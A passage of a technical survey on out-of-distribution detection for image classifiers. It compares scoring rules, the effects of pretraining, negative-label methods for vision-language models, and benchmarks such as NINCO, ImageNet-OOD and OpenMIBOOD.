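Pretrained networks differ widely in the images and labels they were trained on. Of the eight supervised classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, only the ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet-1k alone. Three were first trained on ImageNet-21k's labels. Two others were first trained to fill in hidden parts of images, then on ImageNet-21k's labels. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were pretrained without labels on about 142 million and 1.7 billion images, respectively, and Rozumnyi and colleagues trained only a new last layer on ImageNet-1k. DINOv2 may therefore have trained on images of fur seals without the label "fur seal", which networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k have learned.

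A zero-shot model classifies images using only the names of the classes. The zero-shot setting rules out fine-tuning on ID images but allows the test images to overlap with the pretraining data (Chen, Gao and Xu, 2024, *Conjugated Semantic Pool Improves OOD Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*). The user decides what is ID by listing class names, so adding "donut" to the list makes photographs of donuts ID without changing the model.

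OpenOOD v1.5 normally requires the classifier to train on the ID images. It makes an exception for CLIP, which was trained on images with captions, and DINOv2, as a first look at large pretrained models. It also keeps the classes of OOD training images separate from those of OOD test images. This separation is hard to check for models pretrained on huge web collections.

### How much pretraining helps

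Bitterwolf and colleagues tested several architectures with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining. The table gives each network's accuracy on ImageNet-1k and its mean FPR95 over the 64 classes of NINCO, their hand-checked OOD set. "1k" means trained on ImageNet-1k alone, and "21k" means pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The best rule is whichever of eleven scoring rules has the lowest FPR95 for that network.

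| Network | Accuracy, 1k | Accuracy, 21k | MSP, 1k | MSP, 21k | Best rule, 1k | Best rule, 21k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (384 pixels) | 81.1 | 86.0 | 69.5 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 27.5 |
| SwinV2-B | 84.6 | 86.3 | 69.9 | 51.1 | 60.0 | 37.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84.4 | 86.3 | 64.7 | 47.2 | 58.6 | 40.5 |
| BiT | 78.0 | 82.3 | 78.8 | 67.8 | 64.1 | 40.7 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 85.1 | 85.6 | 65.3 | 50.7 | 54.4 | 45.4 |
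| DeiT3-B (384 pixels) | 85.1 | 86.7 | 67.3 | 61.8 | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| DeiT3-B (224 pixels) | 83.8 | 85.7 | 70.3 | 64.8 | 61.9 | 53.2 |

Pretraining lowered FPR95 in every row, by an average of 12.9 points with MSP and 17.2 with the best rule. Better accuracy explains only part of the drop. EfficientNetV2-M gained half a point of accuracy, but its FPR95 with MSP fell by 14.6 points.

Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that pretraining on ImageNet-21k makes the classifier more accurate, which helps MSP, and produces features that better separate known from unknown images. But a feature-based rule may not benefit on every network. Mahalanobis improved from 60.0% to 27.5% on ViT-B but hardly changed on SwinV2-B (63.9% to 62.8%) or EfficientNetV2-M (62.5% to 62.9%).

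Other kinds of pretraining gave high accuracy but disappointing detection. One EfficientNet-B7 was also trained on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images, using labels predicted by another network. It was more accurate than the version trained on ImageNet-1k alone (86.8% versus 84.9%), but its best FPR95 was slightly worse (55.7% versus 53.7%). With Mahalanobis, FPR95 rose from 68.1% to 87.4%.

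Two vision transformers pretrained with CLIP's method and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k had accuracies of 86.2% and 86.6%, slightly above the ViT-B in the table. Their best FPR95 values were 53.7% and 49.1%, far worse than ViT-B's 27.5%. Versions with an extra training stage on about 12,000 ImageNet classes did better, at 39.1% and 40.1%. Training on many class labels may therefore produce more useful features for this task than training on captions. But the labels can't be the only factor, because DeiT3-B was also trained on ImageNet-21k's labels and did much worse than ViT-B.

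Nor does pretraining remove every weakness. Even after ImageNet-21k pretraining, ConvNeXt-B with ViM or Mahalanobis still accepted every plain black, white or grey image.

### Checking for classes seen in pretraining

If pretraining helps mainly because the pretraining data included some of the "unknown" classes, the improvement should be larger on those classes. NINCO allows a rough test because 55 of its classes overlap with ImageNet-21k classes and nine do not. Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference between the two groups.

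The table shows by how many points ImageNet-21k pretraining lowered FPR95, based on their published results averaged over the seven pairs of networks above.

| Scoring rule | 9 classes not in ImageNet-21k | 55 classes in ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 21.2 | 13.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 13.9 | 13.3 |

With MSP, the improvement was about twice as large on the classes that the network had probably seen, and it was larger in all seven pairs. With Mahalanobis, it was larger on the other classes. Having seen a class therefore gave no consistent advantage across rules, but the MSP results are a reason not to rule out an advantage. Bitterwolf and colleagues advise caution because there are only nine classes and the groups differ in difficulty. Networks without pretraining also scored differently on the two groups.

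Pretraining on a class doesn't guarantee that the detector will reject it, as the pretrained ViT-B's failure on fur seals shows. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k's 1,000 classes may weaken distinctions that the network learned in pretraining, or the scoring rule may fail to use them.

The check depends on knowing ImageNet-21k's class list. It is of little use for models trained on web images, where a missing label wouldn't show that the pictures lacked that kind of object.

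### Mahalanobis++ and the effect of the rule

Conclusions about pretraining can also depend on the scoring rule. The table shows how much they change with Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++, which divides each feature vector by its length before measuring distances. The values are FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k, the OOD set that Rozumnyi and colleagues built from mislabelled validation images. "Relative++" applies the same normalisation to relative Mahalanobis.

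| Classifier | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Relative | Relative++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.0 | 82.3 | 83.7 | 80.2 |
| SwinV2-B | 84.6 | 76.5 | 81.7 | 75.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 79.7 | 70.7 | 76.3 | 69.2 |
| ViT-B | 69.2 | 69.0 | 70.2 | 70.5 |
| DINOv2-g | 69.9 | 70.1 | 69.3 | 69.5 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 75.6 | 68.2 | 67.9 | 67.8 |
| EVA02-L | 66.7 | 65.0 | 66.4 | 65.0 |
| DINOv3-7B | 93.0 | 74.8 | 70.2 | 64.4 |

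DINOv3-7B is the worst of the eight classifiers with ordinary Mahalanobis, slightly behind the ResNet-50, and the best with Relative++. A researcher who tested only Mahalanobis might conclude that pretraining on 1.7 billion images hurts detection, while one who tested only Relative++ might conclude that it helps. The effect of normalisation varies among pretrained networks, and it made almost no difference for ViT-B and DINOv2-g.

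One of the two normalised rules was the best of 21 for six of the eight classifiers, but often by a small margin, such as 2.1 points on the ResNet-50.

### How vision-language models detect unknown images

A vision-language model such as CLIP has one network for images and another for text. From captioned images, the two networks learn to give matching images and texts similar vectors, called embeddings. This lets a user build a classifier from class names alone.

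The text network first turns each class name into an embedding. Rozumnyi and colleagues put each name into eight short phrases and average the results. The image network then turns the picture into an embedding $h(x)$. With both embeddings scaled to length 1, their dot product is the cosine similarity, which is higher the better the text $t$ fits the picture. An exponential magnifies the differences:

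$$a(x,t) = \exp\!\big(h(x)^\top t/\tau\big)$$

With their temperature of $\tau = 0.01$, raising the similarity by 0.01 multiplies $a$ by about 2.7. Dividing by the sum over the $C$ class names gives probabilities, and the MCM score (maximum concept matching) is the largest of them:

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_c \frac{a(x,t_c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} a(x,t_j)}$$

MCM computes MSP from an image's similarity to each class name instead of from the outputs of a trained last layer. An image that matches every name poorly can therefore still get a high score if it matches one slightly better than the others.

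NegLabel addresses this by adding $M$ negative labels, which are names for things outside the ID classes. Let $P(x)$ be the picture's total fit to the ID names and $N(x)$ its total fit to the negative labels, whose embeddings are $\hat{t}_m$. The score is the share of the total that falls on the ID names:

$$S_{\text{NegLabel}}(x) = \frac{P(x)}{P(x)+N(x)}, \qquad P(x)=\sum_{c=1}^{C} a(x,t_c), \qquad N(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{M} a(x,\hat{t}_m)$$

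The score is close to 1 if the picture fits the ID names much better than the negative ones, and close to 0 in the opposite case. Suppose the ID classes are husky, malamute and teapot, the negative labels are "whale" and "bridge", and two photographs have these invented similarities:

| Photograph | husky | malamute | teapot | "whale" | "bridge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky (ID) | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
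| Whale (OOD) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

MCM gives both photographs 0.88, because "husky" scores 0.02 higher than "malamute" in both. NegLabel gives the husky almost exactly 1 and the whale about 0.0001. If "whale" were missing from the negative list, the whale's score would rise to 0.96 with the same model, picture and formula.

### Where the negative words come from

NegLabel starts with tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet and keeps those least similar to the ID class names, so that ID images rarely match them. The user chooses how many to keep.

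Chen and colleagues explain why keeping more words helps at first and then hurts. In their simplified model, a negative label either matches an image or doesn't, and a detector counts the matches. A label matches an ID image with average probability $q_1$ and an OOD image with average probability $q_2$. With $m$ labels and a threshold that accepts half of the ID images, the share of OOD images accepted is

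$$\text{FPR50} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\text{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{2}}\cdot\frac{q_1-q_2}{\sqrt{q_2(1-q_2)-v_2}}\right)$$

where $v_2$ is the variance of the match probability across labels for OOD images. The function erf rises from −1 to 1 and is 0 at 0. If $q_1$ is smaller than $q_2$, the input is negative, and a larger $m$ lowers the error. But the later words resemble the ID names more, so $q_1$ rises towards $q_2$. If the two became equal, the detector would be no better than guessing. The best number therefore lies somewhere in between, and their experiments show the same fall and rise.

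The formula assumes that labels match independently, which synonyms do not. Chen and colleagues give this as one reason larger dictionaries don't reliably help. Another is that larger dictionaries add many rare words, which the model may not have learned or the test images may not show. Chen and colleagues added made-up descriptions such as "white creature" and "communal place", each of which can match many kinds of unknown object, and report a 7.89% improvement in FPR95 over NegLabel.

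A word's usefulness depends partly on what the test images show. Two studies that use NegLabel with the same model, images and formula can get different results if their word lists differ.

### The same models with different words

Rozumnyi and colleagues measured how much the word list matters by testing eight vision-language models on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

| Negative words | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|
| None (best of seven rules for each model) | 77.8 |
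| 5,000 WordNet words | 74.6 |
| EOE: 500 generated categories | 70.2 |
| About 19,600 generated near-siblings | 58.6 |
| WordNet words and near-siblings | 58.8 |
| The test set's own 522 labels | 13.8 |

The near-siblings come from asking GPT-5.4 to name 20 things closely related to each ID class, then removing any that were ID classes themselves. EOE also uses a language model to suggest unknown categories, but its formula has an additional penalty term. The other lists use the NegLabel formula.

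Near-siblings beat WordNet words for all eight models, by 16 points on average. This is partly because NegLabel keeps the WordNet words farthest from the ID names, while many Fi-ImageNet-1k images show a close relative of an ID class. For example, a list that leaves out names similar to "lynx" is unlikely to include "black-footed cat".

The 13.8% result is only a bound, because nobody deploying a detector knows in advance which unknown objects will appear. It does show that the models' embeddings can separate most of these images from ID images if the right names are available.

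Rozumnyi and colleagues attribute the 45-point gap between near-siblings and the correct names to names missing from the word list. That probably explains much of it, but the list of correct names is also short and contains no irrelevant words that an ID image might match. A practical list would need many more words to cover the same objects, and extra words can hurt detection. When they combined the near-siblings from ten runs of GPT-5.4, giving about 74 per class, FPR95 rose to 60.9%. Even if a practical list included every correct name, its FPR95 might still be well above 13.8%.

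The best list also depends on the OOD images. The next table gives mean FPR95 for the same eight models on other sets, with Fi-ImageNet-1k for comparison. Places and SSB-hard are the full sets, including their images of ID objects.

| OOD set | WordNet | Near-siblings | Both | Test set's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 1.2 | 40.4 | 5.2 | – |
| Places | 47.7 | 73.4 | 63.1 | – |
| NINCO | 44.9 | 50.4 | 40.7 | 5.3 |
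| SSB-hard | 62.3 | 61.8 | 57.6 | 22.9 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 66.3 | 55.5 | 53.6 | 17.0 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 74.6 | 58.6 | 58.8 | 13.8 |

WordNet words are 39 points better than near-siblings on iNaturalist and 16 points worse on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Someone who developed a list on one of these sets would probably reject the list that works best on the other. The combined list has the lowest average over the 13 sets other than Fi-ImageNet-1k, at 46.8% against 47.2% for WordNet.

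The wording of a language model prompt can change the result. EOE has three standard prompts, and their FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k ranged from 70.2% to 83.4%. MCM, which needs no negative words, scored 79.7%. The prompt that did best on Fi-ImageNet-1k was 12.5 points worse than another on Places. Across repeated generations with the best prompt, EOE's results had a standard deviation of 7.8 points, compared with 1.0 to 1.5 points for the near-siblings. A fair comparison should therefore use several generations, and authors should publish the generated words as well as the prompt.

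With near-siblings as negative words, the strongest vision-language model, SigLIP2-g, reached an FPR95 of 51.3% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, compared with 64.4% for the best supervised classifier. Without negative words, its best result was 71.8%, so the words account for its lead, not the fact that it hadn't trained on ImageNet-1k's labelling errors. The supervised detectors had no comparable list of likely unknowns, so the two systems had different information.

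### What a fair comparison should hold equal

One position is to compare only models with equal pretraining. On NINCO, pretraining ViT-B on ImageNet-21k improved Mahalanobis by 32.5 points. On the ViT-B trained only on ImageNet-1k, the best of the eleven rules beat the worst by 16.5 points. A new rule tested on the pretrained network could therefore beat every older result from the ImageNet-1k network without being a better rule. Equal pretraining also matters for claims about unfamiliar objects, because a detector that rejects an SSB-hard image may be using a class its network learned in pretraining.

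Equal pretraining is hard to arrange for web-scale models because few groups could retrain CLIP or DINOv3 on the same images. Limiting the comparison to models trained only on ImageNet-1k would exclude many of the best detectors, and the results might have little bearing on current practice. For example, Mahalanobis looks mediocre on networks trained only on ImageNet-1k, but it was the best detector that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested on the pretrained ViT-B.

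The other position is to compare whole systems as people would deploy them and disclose the data each was trained on. A user who wants to reject photographs of donuts has no reason to mind if the model saw donuts during pretraining. If a vision-language model with generated negative words rejects more unknown images than a fine-tuned classifier, it is the better detector for those images. Such a comparison can't show whether the advantage comes from the pretraining data, the network, the scoring rule or the negative words.

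The right comparison depends on the claim. For a claim about a scoring rule, authors should run every rule on the same trained weights, and preferably repeat the comparison for several kinds of pretraining, because the ranking may change between them. Vision-language methods should also use the same negative words, unless the study is testing the words. For a claim about a complete system, the models can differ, but authors should name the pretraining data, any fine-tuning and the source of the negative words. They should also say whether the OOD classes or images appear in the pretraining data, or that they don't know.

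## What does a high rank on ImageNet-1k leave unknown?

If two detectors use the same network, test images and tuning procedure, comparing their AUROCs is fair. But a higher AUROC doesn't show what the better detector responds to, or whether it would also score higher on other kinds of images.

A detector may reject a photograph because it shows an unfamiliar object, or because it looks different from the training photographs in some other way. Semantic shift is a change in which classes appear, and covariate shift is a change in how images of the same classes look. Most OOD test sets combine the two, because their images show new classes and come from a different source than ImageNet-1k.

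### ImageNet-OOD: new classes from the same source

In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to isolate semantic shift by taking OOD images from ImageNet-21k, which was collected the same way as ImageNet-1k. They removed the ImageNet-1k classes and every class above or below one of them in the WordNet hierarchy. They also removed all organisms, because WordNet handles everyday groupings of living things inconsistently. For example, "herbivore" is not above "cattle" in the hierarchy, although the "herbivore" images include cattle.

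A classifier may also learn broader categories than its labels suggest. One trained on dogs and vehicles may learn only to tell animals from vehicles, so a cat could count either as a new class or as an unusual animal. Yang and colleagues therefore used the hierarchy to widen each known class as far as possible without merging it with another, and removed any candidate that fell inside a widened class.

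They then spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand, leaving out those that people can't reliably tell from a known class, as with viola and violin. Finally, they spent six hours reviewing the images and removing mislabelled ones, which left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

They tested nine scoring rules on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1k. The table gives the average AUROC in percent. Max-Cosine uses the angle between an image's features and each class's weights, and ASH-B is a version of ASH. For the third column, they replaced the usual ID images with ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in other styles, such as paintings and cartoons.

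| Scoring rule | ImageNet-1k vs OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1k vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R vs ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 |
| MaxLogit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 36.3 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 35.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 |
| KNN | 76.0 | 59.3 | 36.9 |

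On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beats MSP by 5.5 points and ViM beats it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B is slightly worse than MSP, ViM is level with it, and the largest improvement over MSP is 0.9 points, from Max-Cosine.

Every rule is below 50% in the third column, so a cartoon of a known object usually scores lower than an ordinary photograph of an unknown one. MSP is the least affected. For a user who wants to find new classes, a change of style is more likely to cause errors with the other eight rules.

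Some altered images may be further from the training data than the images of unknown objects are. To check this, Yang and colleagues used a separate network to measure each image's distance from its nearest ImageNet-1k image, and compared groups at similar distances. Energy, ViM and ReAct still detected the ImageNet-R images more easily than the ImageNet-OOD images.

In another experiment, the researchers zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly. The original photograph scored higher than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images with MSP, Energy, ViM and ReAct. After the zoom, the network still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence, and the photograph's MSP score was higher than those of 95.3% of the ImageNet-OOD images. But with ViM and ReAct, it scored higher than only about 62% and 61% of them. This is one chosen example, so it doesn't show how common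 the effect is.

They also ran the rules on five networks with random weights. An untrained network has learned no classes, so a detector that uses one should do no better than guessing. Detection on ImageNet-OOD was close to the 50% expected from guessing, but several rules gave blurred images lower scores than ordinary ones and noisy images higher scores. These rules can therefore respond to blur and noise even when the network has learned nothing. The ImageNet-OOD result suggests that its images are much like ImageNet-1k's in such basic visual properties.

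The small gains over MSP call for some caution because the study used the settings that each rule's designers recommended, and one setting may not suit 13 different networks. That could help explain ReAct's poor result. ImageNet-OOD also contains no animals or plants, so the ranking may differ for unfamiliar species.

### Catching new classes or catching mistakes

Some researchers want a detector to reject any image the classifier gets wrong, whether or not its class is new. This task is called failure detection. On ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-OOD together, MSP has an AUROC of 86.9% at failure detection and MaxLogit has 84.1%, although MaxLogit is slightly better at detecting new classes (80.5% versus 79.8%).

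Yang and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the two rules score known objects that the network has mislabelled. Both rules rank the unknown images almost identically, but MaxLogit gives the mislabelled objects higher scores, which accounts for its advantage. Accepting those images is correct when the task is to detect new classes, but it doesn't help a user who wants to be warned about wrong labels.

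### Full-spectrum detection

Many blurred or restyled images still show known classes, so a detector that rejects all such images would make a classifier less useful. Full-spectrum detection tests for this by adding altered images of known classes to the ID test set. The detector must accept them and still reject the OOD images.

In the ImageNet-1k version, Zhang and colleagues add 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, which has 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. They also add ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of photographs of the known classes, and ImageNet-R. The OOD images are the same as in OpenOOD's standard test. The table gives AUROC in percent for three rules on an ordinary ResNet-50.

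| Scoring rule | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 | 60.79 | 85.23 | 72.32 |
| GradNorm | 72.96 | 62.70 | 90.25 | 83.49 |
| SHE | 73.78 | 61.21 | 90.92 | 83.04 |

Most of the tested methods scored more than 10 points lower on the full-spectrum near-OOD test than on the standard one. MOS lost the least, falling from 72.85% to 66.17%. MSP beat GradNorm and SHE on the standard test but lost to both on the full-spectrum test. The best combination of detection method and training method also changed, from ASH with AugMix to SHE with AugMix.

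Of the nine rules in the ImageNet-OOD study, MSP was the least affected by altered images. But that study didn't include GradNorm or SHE, and both lost fewer points than MSP in these results.

Whether a detector should accept altered images depends on how well the classifier handles them. Zhang and colleagues argue that rejecting a blurry photo of a dog wastes the classifier's ability to handle blur. But the ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.18% on the standard ID images to 54.35% on the full-spectrum set, so a detector that accepted all of these images would accept many that the classifier mislabels. A full-spectrum score is most relevant to users whose classifier still works on altered images.

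### Simple images that good detectors accept

A detector that does well on photographs can still fail on much simpler inputs. In NINCO's synthetic tests, ViM and both versions of Mahalanobis often accepted plain images that any detector should reject. Two rules based on the angle between feature vectors did better, and each failed more than one test on only seven of the 26 networks.

Detectors can rank differently on the synthetic tests and the photographs. Relative Mahalanobis does well on NINCO's photographs despite doing poorly on the synthetic images. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that CLIP, used without any training on ImageNet-1k, did well on the synthetic tests but worse than ordinary ImageNet-1k classifiers on the photographs.

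A detector can give opposite results on similar synthetic images. On a ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21k, ViM accepted only 0.5% of single-colour images but all of the black ones. Someone who tested only a few random colours would have missed the failure. MSP also failed one of the other tests, accepting 60.5% of the images on a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1k.

### Medical images

The clearest evidence that ImageNet-1k rankings may not transfer to another field comes from medicine. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, tested 24 post-hoc methods on three benchmarks, each with its own classifier:

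- **MIDOG** uses small crops from microscope images of tumours. The classifier separates dividing cells, cells that resemble them, and everything else. The near-OOD images include other cancer types, some from dogs.
- **PhaKIR** uses video frames from gallbladder operations. The classifier identifies the surgical instrument, and the near-OOD images come from operations with different instruments.
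- **OASIS-3** uses brain scans. The classifier separates healthy people from people with Alzheimer's disease, and the near-OOD images include scans showing strokes and tumours.

The next table compares each rule's average near-OOD AUROC on these benchmarks with its near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1k. The ranks cover the 17 rules that have results both on these benchmarks and in OpenOOD v1.5's ImageNet-1k evaluation.

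| Scoring rule | ImageNet-1k AUROC | ImageNet-1k rank | Medical AUROC | Medical rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 78.17 | 1 | 57.57 | 8 |
| ReAct | 77.38 | 2 | 58.67 | 7 |
| TempScale | 77.14 | 3 | 52.76 | 13 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 76.99 | 4 | 63.88 | 6 |
| MaxLogit | 76.46 | 6 | 48.74 | 16 |
| MSP | 76.02 | 7 | 53.19 | 12 |
| ViM | 72.08 | 13 | 80.74 | 2 |
| KNN | 71.10 | 14 | 71.58 | 4 |
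| Mahalanobis | 55.44 | 15 | 78.61 | 3 |
| Mahalanobis ensemble | 49.67 | 17 | 96.14 | 1 |

The rule that ranks last on ImageNet-1k ranks first on the medical images. Across all 17 rules, the correlation between the two rankings is about −0.4, so rules that rank high on ImageNet-1k tend to rank low on the medical images. Without the Mahalanobis ensemble, the correlation is still about −0.3. ImageNet-1k's far-OOD ranking is no better a guide to the medical ranking, with a correlation of about −0.1.

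The ensemble's 96.14% may partly reflect what it learned about the collections it was tested on. It learns how much weight to give each network layer from examples of ID and OOD images. Gutbrod and colleagues took these examples from the same near-OOD collections as the test images, though they used different images for the test.

The ensemble also seems to respond mainly to covariate shift. It often fails to detect one group of MIDOG images that show a different tumour type but come from the same scanner and institution as the ID images. It separates another group almost perfectly, but those images also differ in species, scanner and institution. Early layers record simple properties such as edges and colours, which can reveal a change of scanner. The ensemble may therefore be poor at detecting an unfamiliar disease in images from a hospital's own equipment.

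The benchmarks also define OOD more broadly than the ImageNet-1k tests do. In OASIS-3, CT scans are near-OOD even when they show the same people with the same diagnoses as the MRI scans, because a classifier trained on MRI probably can't use them. Under the ImageNet-1k definition, such scans would be altered images of known classes. The reversal in rank may therefore come partly from the broader definition, as well as from the change to medical images.

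Gutbrod and colleagues suggest two further causes: medical images vary less than everyday photographs, and the classifiers have fewer classes. Having few classes can't be enough on its own, because CIFAR-10 has only ten and Mahalanobis still does worse than MSP on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets (84.20% against 88.03%).

Results also differ greatly within medicine. ASH scores 76.52% on the near-OOD images for OASIS-3 but 40.17% on those for PhaKIR. On MIDOG, every rule except the ensemble scores between 51% and 66%, so even the second-best rule is a weak detector. The labels "near" and "far" don't reliably predict difficulty either. On PhaKIR, ViM scores 81.14% on the near-OOD images but only 55.34% on the far-OOD images, which come from entirely different procedures.

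### Repeated use of the same test sets

Researchers have compared new methods on the four MOS test sets since 2021, and every OOD set in OpenOOD v1.5 is public. Even if nobody tunes a method on the test images, methods that do well on them are more likely to attract attention. The top published methods may therefore rank high partly because they suit these particular sets.

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a method's lead over a baseline is $d = g + s$, where $g$ is the part that carries over to other OOD images and $s$ is specific to the test set. If $g$ and $s$ vary independently across methods, with normal distributions centred on zero, the expected lead on new images is

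$$E[g \mid d] = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_s^2}\, d$$

where $\sigma_g$ and $\sigma_s$ are the standard deviations of the two parts. If these are equal, a method that leads by 4 points on the familiar test set should lead by about 2 on a new one. Adding more images of the same kind doesn't help, because $s$ is a real advantage on that kind of image.

Gains of several points on OpenImage-O almost disappear on ImageNet-OOD, which fits this pattern. But overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because MaxLogit's lead over MSP also shrinks, from 3.3 points to 0.7, and MaxLogit is older than OpenImage-O and has no settings to tune. At least part of the change must come from the images.

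The high error rates on Fi-ImageNet-1k are also weak evidence of overfitting. People had mistaken its images for known classes, so even a detector that wasn't selected using a public test set would probably make many errors on them.

A more direct test of overfitting would use new images to build a test set the same way as an old one. For example, researchers could choose another 110 plant classes from iNaturalist, as Huang and Li did, and check whether the leads of published methods shrink. None of the studies above does this, so they leave the amount of overfitting unknown.

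### The objection that detectors measure the wrong thing

A more basic criticism applies to any test set. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only on known classes need not learn the features that separate them from everything else. A network trained to distinguish cars from trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog has the features it uses to identify trucks.

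They argue that logit-based rules measure the network's uncertainty among the known labels and feature-based rules measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images, but neither measures whether the image shows a new class.

A network's logits can indicate low confidence on an ID image or high confidence on an OOD one. For example, an image of two known objects is ID, but the network may have low confidence in either label. When Li and colleagues compared such images with ImageNet-OOD, AUROC was only about 60%. In PhaKIR, when the classifier predicted "grasper", its average confidence was 79.07% on familiar images and 94.04% on a set of robotic instruments it had not trained on.

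Li and colleagues also report that logit-based rules do no better than chance on the "striped" images in Textures. This example is weaker because many of those images show zebras, which a detector should accept because zebra is an ImageNet-1k class.

They ran two experiments on features from four networks trained on ImageNet-1k. In the first, they trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of ID and OOD features to separate the two, then tested it on new images. They call this classifier an oracle because it uses information a real detector would not have. Even the oracle could not fully separate the harder sets, and they describe the remaining error as irreducible for any feature-based method.

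In the second, they used ID and OOD images together to select the directions in feature space that worked best for Mahalanobis. AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But directions selected for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so no single selection worked for all three.

"Irreducible" is too strong for the error in the first experiment. A linear classifier can only divide the feature space with a flat boundary. If OOD points surround a group of ID points, no flat boundary separates them, but a rule based on distance from the centre does. Features from earlier layers may also contain information that the last layer has lost. The second experiment is more convincing, because it shows that even useful features don't indicate which of them matter for an unknown class.

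### Do the usual remedies help?

Li and colleagues also test several proposed remedies. Training on OOD images improved detection on most of their CIFAR-10 tests, but it lowered the classifier's accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%. Adding an "unknown" class worked only when the unknown training and test images were similar. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unknown class. It could reject bottles and cans, but not hamsters, which resemble porcupines more than cups.

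Some methods measure how uncertain the network's weights are, for example by comparing several networks. This uncertainty shrinks as ID training data grows, whether or not unknown classes exist. In one experiment with a Bayesian last layer, more ID data made detection worse.

Another proposal is to model the probability density of ID images, $p(x \mid \text{ID})$, and reject images where it is low. But the best possible ranking depends on a ratio that also includes the density of the OOD images:

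$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})}$$

Li and colleagues use single numbers instead of images to illustrate how a better model of the ID data can be a worse OOD detector. ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD values one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the ID values rejects those far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 85.5%. A model that wrongly puts the mean far below 0 gives higher scores to smaller values. Its AUROC is about 92.1%, the best possible here, because OOD values tend to be larger.

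### What one can say in reply

The argument shows that no rule based only on ID data can work for every possible unknown, but not that such rules fail on the unknowns people actually meet. A network trained on 1,000 varied classes has to learn many more features than one that separates cars from trucks, and some of those features will also distinguish new objects. MSP's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD is 79.8%, which is far from perfect but well above the 50% expected by chance.

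Broader training improves the results further. On the same test set, Rozumnyi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 96.2% for EVA02-L with its best rule. This is consistent with the argument about networks trained only on ID classes, because EVA02-L was pretrained on much more than ImageNet-1k. Li and colleagues themselves recommend extensive pretraining over many classes to people who use supervised detectors, but add that it leaves some errors. Even for a very large DINOv2 network, their oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points below perfect.

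The features of vision-language models can separate even most of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images when the negative words include the correct names. In tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, SigLIP2-g had an FPR95 of only 6.0% with the correct names, but 51.3% with generated names. The higher rate supports Li and colleagues' point that a detector needs to know which differences matter.
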